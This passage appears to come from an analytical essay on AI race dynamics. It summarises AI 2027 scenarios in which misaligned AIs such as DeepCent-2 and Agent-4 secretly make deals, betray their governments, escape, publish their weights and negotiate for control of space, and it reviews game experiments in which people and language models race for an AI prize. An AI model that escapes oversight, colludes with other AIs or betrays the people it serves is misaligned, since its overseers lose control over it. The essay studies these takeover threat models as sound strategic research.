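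In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect model and eventually builds Safer-4, which does what its American overseers want. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned, and it secretly offers Safer-4 a deal in which America's side gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In return for "an extra few percent", DeepCent-2 also lets Safer-4 replace the Chinese government. Again the AIs design a Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement, and it runs on chips that can't run anything else. Once these chips make up most of the computing power in both countries, neither side can easily break the deal.

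People do well in the second ending because one of the negotiators is working for them. DeepCent-2 gives up the Earth because it has little use for the planet and has to satisfy a stronger opponent. In the race ending, no negotiator represents people, and the agreement leaves them nothing.

The slowdown ending also gives the two countries very different takeover values. The Chinese government loses everything when its AI betrays it. The American government gives up a minority of space but gets rid of its main rival, which leaves it better off than if DeepCent-2 had been loyal to China. The rule in the first section uses the same $t$ whichever country loses control, so it cannot reflect this difference. If China's leaders believed the story, they would have a strong reason to slow down. American leaders might feel less need to help China with alignment, though in the story they do offer tests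 that could expose DeepCent-2.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up written with the *AI 2027* team, gives the misaligned AIs a better deal. Agent-4, the American model that OpenBrain shut down in the slowdown ending, escapes and joins forces with the Chinese model, here called Deep-2. Although the two AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, they negotiate a combined 75% of space. The remaining 25% goes to the United States and its allies, whose own AI, Elara-3, is loyal.

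In the scenario, Elara-3 concedes this much because it dislikes both risk and loss of life, as the people it serves do, while the other two AIs are more willing to gamble. That can justify some concession, but giving up 75% is a lot. If value is the square root of the share, 25% of space is worth 0.5, whereas a 90% chance of all of it is worth 0.9. The deal makes sense only if a war would be so destructive that even winning would be worth less than about 0.56. War could be that destructive, since the AIs have biological weapons and Russia and China are threatening nuclear war. But a more patient negotiator might have got better terms.

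All three endings depend on a Consensus-1, but this is weak evidence that real AI systems would build one. The follow-up took the idea from *AI 2027* after attempts at two other endings ran into problems. It also treats a collapse of the deal into world war as plausible, and depicts the version in which the deal holds partly because that was easier to work out.

### Why three parties may never settle

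Deals among three parties can be unstable even if everyone keeps their word. As an example that doesn't come from any of these works, suppose two states and an AI are dividing all the world's resources, and any two of them can outvote or overpower the third.

The states might first agree to take half each. The AI, left with nothing, can offer the first state 60% and keep 40%. The second state, which now has nothing, can then offer the AI 50% and keep the rest. The first state can then offer the second 60%, and so on. No division has to end the bidding, because in any split at least one party has something that the other two could take and share. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core.

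A division can be stable if fighting would destroy enough of what is being divided. If a fight would destroy a fraction $c$ of the total, two parties gain by turning on the third only if its share is larger than $c$. An equal three-way split is therefore stable if a fight would destroy at least a third of the total, while a split that gives one party half is stable only if a fight would destroy at least half. The parties could also stop switching alliances if one were strong enough to defeat the other two together, or if all three had to agree to any change.

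Consensus-1 ends the bidding differently, by making one agreement impossible to replace. Being in the first coalition that can enforce its deal is therefore very valuable. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese government is left out of that coalition, and by the time it finds out, it has nothing left to offer. In the race ending, the two governments could have formed a coalition against the AIs when China asked for a pause, but the United States refused.

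### Courting the AI first

The prospect of a bargain with AI could slow the race if people need time to arrange one. They might have to pass laws, set up ways to check each side's promises, or train an AI they trust to negotiate for them. Suppose these preparations would raise the value of an AI takeover from 0 to 0.3, a rival's victory is worth 0.5, and the probabilities are the same as in the first section. The table shows how the result depends on who could get the bargain.

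| When a bargain is available | Expected value of racing | Expected value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.56 | 0.585 |
| Only after holding back | 0.56 | 0.615 |
| Either way | 0.65 | 0.615 |
| Only after racing | 0.65 | 0.585 |

The actor in the last row thinks the AI will deal only with whoever reaches it first, so the possibility of bargaining gives it another reason to race. Even if an actor can get the same terms without hurrying, that possibility still favours racing because it reduces the fear of losing control. It encourages restraint only if rushing would spoil the chance of a deal.

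States can also race to court an AI. Suppose that two states would split everything evenly if neither courted the AI, with a 10% risk of takeover. A state that courts the AI alone gets 60%, the AI gets 40%, and the rival state gets nothing, but the freedom the state grants the AI raises the takeover risk to 20%. If both states court the AI, it can play them off against each other until the winner keeps only 20%. Each state then has an even chance of winning, and the takeover risk is still 20%. If a takeover is worth nothing to the states, a state's expected share is 45% if neither courts the AI, 48% if it courts the AI alone, zero if only its rival does, and 8% if both do.

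| | Rival doesn't court the AI | Rival courts the AI |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't court the AI | 0.45 | 0 |
| It courts the AI | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Both states court the AI and each gets 0.08, when each could have had 0.45 if both had left it alone. If they instead negotiated with the AI together, gave it 20%, split the rest evenly and kept the takeover risk at 10%, each would get 0.36. But each would still be tempted to make the AI a private offer, because a state could get 0.48 that way, so each would need some way to know that the other wasn't negotiating privately.

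Countries with no advanced AI of their own might be the most willing to make such an offer. In the follow-up scenario, Agent-4 publishes its weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. It then tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the United States plans to dominate them. The United States threatens to cut off trade with any country that hosts Agent-4. It also offers other countries 15% of its AI computing power and gives its closest allies votes on the most important decisions. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, refuse the conditions and begin using Agent-4.

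Whether a government agrees to host a misaligned AI depends largely on what it expects from an American victory. Suppose it thinks hosting has an even chance of bringing it something worth 0.5 and an even chance of ending in a takeover worth nothing. Hosting is then worth 0.25, so the government should accept if life as an American client is worth 0.2 and refuse if it is worth 0.3. If the United States offered other governments a better deal, the AI would have fewer of them to recruit, provided that they believed the offer would last. In the scenario, the United States doesn't guarantee access to its future models, which gives wary governments a good reason to consider other offers.

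The *AI 2027* team has since described the future it would prefer in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. The two countries would make this deal while AI systems were still too weak to bargain for either country's support. They would then have to keep it until 2040, while the systems they were building became able to offer each of them more.

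## How people and language models play AI race games

The models in the earlier sections describe what actors should do if they weigh probabilities and payoffs correctly. Real players may not, so researchers have had people, and then language models, play simplified AI races. Other researchers have run role-playing games in which participants act as governments and AI companies.

### A race for two players

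In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants, each running a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6.

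The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser got no prize but always kept the points from the individual rounds.

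Those points are worth little compared with the prize. A player who is always safe against an always unsafe rival comes second and keeps 5.4 points on average, about 4% of the 121.6 the rival gets if it avoids a setback. The table shows one player's average payoff if each player sticks to one choice throughout.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| It is unsafe, the rival safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
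| It is safe, the rival unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, unsafe development is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt.

Players could also change their choice from round to round, which makes it harder to keep playing safe. Against a rival that is always safe, one unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race, that round carries a setback risk of only 10%, even in the 90% group.

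A player can also score more by coming second on purpose, because the loser doesn't face the setback. Suppose the rival always plays unsafe and the maximum risk is 90%. A player who plays safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points on average, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival throughout.

### What people did

The data supported neither of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56% of the time both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with a maximum risk of 90%, though the researchers had expected less of it at 90%. They also found no significant relationship between how players raced and their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, though they had expected these attitudes to predict racing.

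In the 10% group, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time, significantly more often than in the other two groups. But the researchers added this group after seeing how the first participants behaved, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that accounted for players' characteristics and paired players' influence on each other.

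The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses, in which the researchers used 2,888 decisions to estimate how earlier events in a race changed the odds of an unsafe choice. The table shows results from their fullest regression, with two coefficients combined in the third row.

| Earlier event | Coefficient | Odds of an unsafe choice multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's last choice was unsafe | 0.607 | 1.83 |
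| Each step ahead, if both last chose safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Each step ahead, if only the player last chose unsafe | 0.170 | 1.19 |
| The player's first choice was unsafe | 0.217 | 1.24 |

The first row applies to players whose own last choice was safe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development after a round in which both players had chosen safe development, but not after a round in which they had chosen unsafe development themselves. The increase after safe rounds is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the regression leaves out players' first choices.

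The rival's last choice is a better predictor, but its coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in a regression that gives each pair its own baseline. Some pairs may have been more aggressive from the start, which would make the players look as if they were copying each other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these coefficients as the effect of one choice on the next.

If players copy each other, restraint can spread, as *Against racing to AGI* claims. With that paper's payoffs, holding back first would be justified only if it raised a rival's chance of holding back from half to more than two thirds. A coefficient of 0.607 would raise it to 65%, and one of 0.282 to only 57%. We can't infer from a game played for a few pounds how strongly governments would respond, but in this game, people's tendency to return restraint may have been slightly too weak to justify holding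 back first.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and three models from Google's Gemini Flash series. Most of these are small, cheap models, although the paper's full title includes the word "frontier". In the main comparison, each model played against a copy of itself. Tied players again split the prize equally, and each player faced its own risk of a setback.

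Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

Players with similar averages can play very differently. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its rival's last choice carried only 7% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted its decisions, compared with 48% for people. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its average of 33% suggests that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. This policy earns the most for two identical players who can each make only one choice for the whole race.

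People also varied much more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play, and two covered nearly all of the Claude models' play. A simulation that used one model to represent many governments or companies would therefore miss much of the variety in how people race.

A short instruction could also greatly change a model's play. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no correlation with unsafe play. The models' choices therefore reflect the prompt as much as the incentives in the race.

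It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. These results are a good reason to test a model's understanding before interpreting its choices, but they don't establish that Claude Opus 5, for example, was confused.

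The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Everyone tied for the lead shared the prize. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 84% to 87% of the time. Adding a player also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the prompt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more competitors.

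In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With a risk-seeking executive in the prompt, it did so 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading or tied. Pham and colleagues suggest this reversal may occur because unsafe players move faster and so end up in front. Because players' choices affect their position in this way, it is also hard to measure how falling behind affects people.

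### Governments and companies around a table

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising resembles the politics of an AI race more closely. Its players usually form four teams, representing the United States, China and two technology companies. They negotiate, spy on each other and choose research projects, sometimes in secret, while a facilitator decides what happens. Dice rolls determine some outcomes, including whether the most advanced AI is safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

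In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Often, several teams completed advanced AI in the final turn, and the world fared badly if any of their systems was unsafe. The facilitators offered almost every team about to deploy such a system the chance to delay for safety, and none took it. Teams made few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly, and these often failed because someone secretly broke them.

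Over these four years, the three facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that protects the autonomy of Western states. They still preferred Western values, but thought that losing the race with autonomy intact would be a "far better outcome than global or existential catastrophe". In the expected-value rule, such an agreement raises $l$, and it also gives the losing side less reason to attack. The facilitators acknowledge that the West would need a way to stop China from breaking the agreement after winning.

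Their change of mind also reflects how players portrayed China. Teams playing the Chinese government tended to put safe AI first, so games that China won often had a lower takeover risk. niplav's analysis of a race with China assumed the opposite. Most players came from Europe and the United States, so their play is poor evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

The facilitators' impressions are closer to expert testimony than to experimental results. The three of them helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, had each of them list lessons separately before they jointly grouped them, but the three had been comparing notes for years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases.

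Such impressions help identify possibilities that a simple model leaves out, such as an attack by the losing side, but are less useful for estimating how often those things would happen. Nobody assigned autonomy agreements to some games and not others, so we can't tell whether an agreement made players less likely to race or attack.

### What happens when the prizes change

Neither the human experiment nor the language-model experiment tests this, because both keep the prizes fixed. In both experiments, each player also bears only their own risk of disaster, whereas in Tan's model a disaster ruins both sides. Some earlier tournament experiments vary what the losers get, so they offer some evidence on how changing the prizes affects behavior.

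In *Grind or Gamble?*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) had groups of three compete for a total of 360 Danish crowns. Each contestant could pay to raise their expected score, to make it more variable, or both. The table shows how much of each the theory predicts they will buy, on a scale from 0 to 30.

| Prizes for first, second and third | Predicted effort | Predicted gambling |
|---|---|---|
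| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 0 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 0 |

As predicted, contestants gambled substantially when the winner took everything and less under the other schemes, although the differences were smaller than the theory implied. Winner-take-all prizes didn't produce significantly more effort, and they were the least popular. Punishing only the last contestant, as in the second row, worked best, with fairly high effort and little gambling. That result could matter for a race between several AI companies, but in a race between two countries, coming second means coming last.

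Raising the reward for last place can increase gambling. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) models contestants who choose how variable their performance will be while its average stays fixed. If four contestants compete for prizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, moving 0.75 from the top prize to the bottom one makes the prizes more equal, but contestants gamble more because finishing third is now barely better than finishing last. The paper's laboratory experiments confirmed that people gamble more when rewards are concentrated at the top. People also gambled more when extra contestants competed for the same number of winning prizes.

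Their theory also implies that with only two contestants, the value of second place doesn't affect how much they gamble, as long as first place is better. The only harm gambling can do in their model is to worsen a contestant's rank, so narrowing the gap between the prizes doesn't change the best strategy. In an AI race, extra risk can also destroy the prize, and a player has to weigh that loss against the gap between first and second place.

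People may also take risks that the prize doesn't justify. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10% of participants took no risk in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when there were fewer contestants and when they no longer saw what the winners had chosen. If AI developers behave similarly, improving the outcome for second place might slow them less than the models predict.

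### An experiment on second place and shared danger

A direct test could adapt the game by Fernández Domingos and Han. Each player would choose one speed for a whole nine-round race, and a coin toss would decide the winner if both chose the same speed. The winner's prize would stay at 100 points, but the loser's prize would be either 0 or 50. An unsafe winner would have a 60% chance of a setback. In some groups, the setback would wipe out both players' earnings. In others, it would leave each player with 30 points, to represent a milder AI takeover that might leave people something.

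The last column of the table shows the minimum probability a player must assign to the rival choosing safe development to expect to do better by choosing it too.

| Loser's prize | Left to each player after a setback | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71% |
| 50 | 0 | 30% |
| 0 | 30 | unsafe is always better |
| 50 | 30 | 46% |

If the models predict people's behavior correctly, players should hold back most often in the second group and least often in the third. Other groups could play with a setback that affected only the winner. In those groups, if a setback left nothing, the larger prize for the loser would reduce the confidence needed from 72% to 6%. The reduction is smaller when the danger is shared because a reckless winner can destroy the loser's prize too.

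The experimenters should assign people to all the groups at random over the same period, to avoid the differences in nationality that complicate the existing results. They should also ask players beforehand what they expect their rivals to do. Better monitoring may help if players race because they distrust their rivals, but those who race despite trusting them may need a better outcome for coming second.
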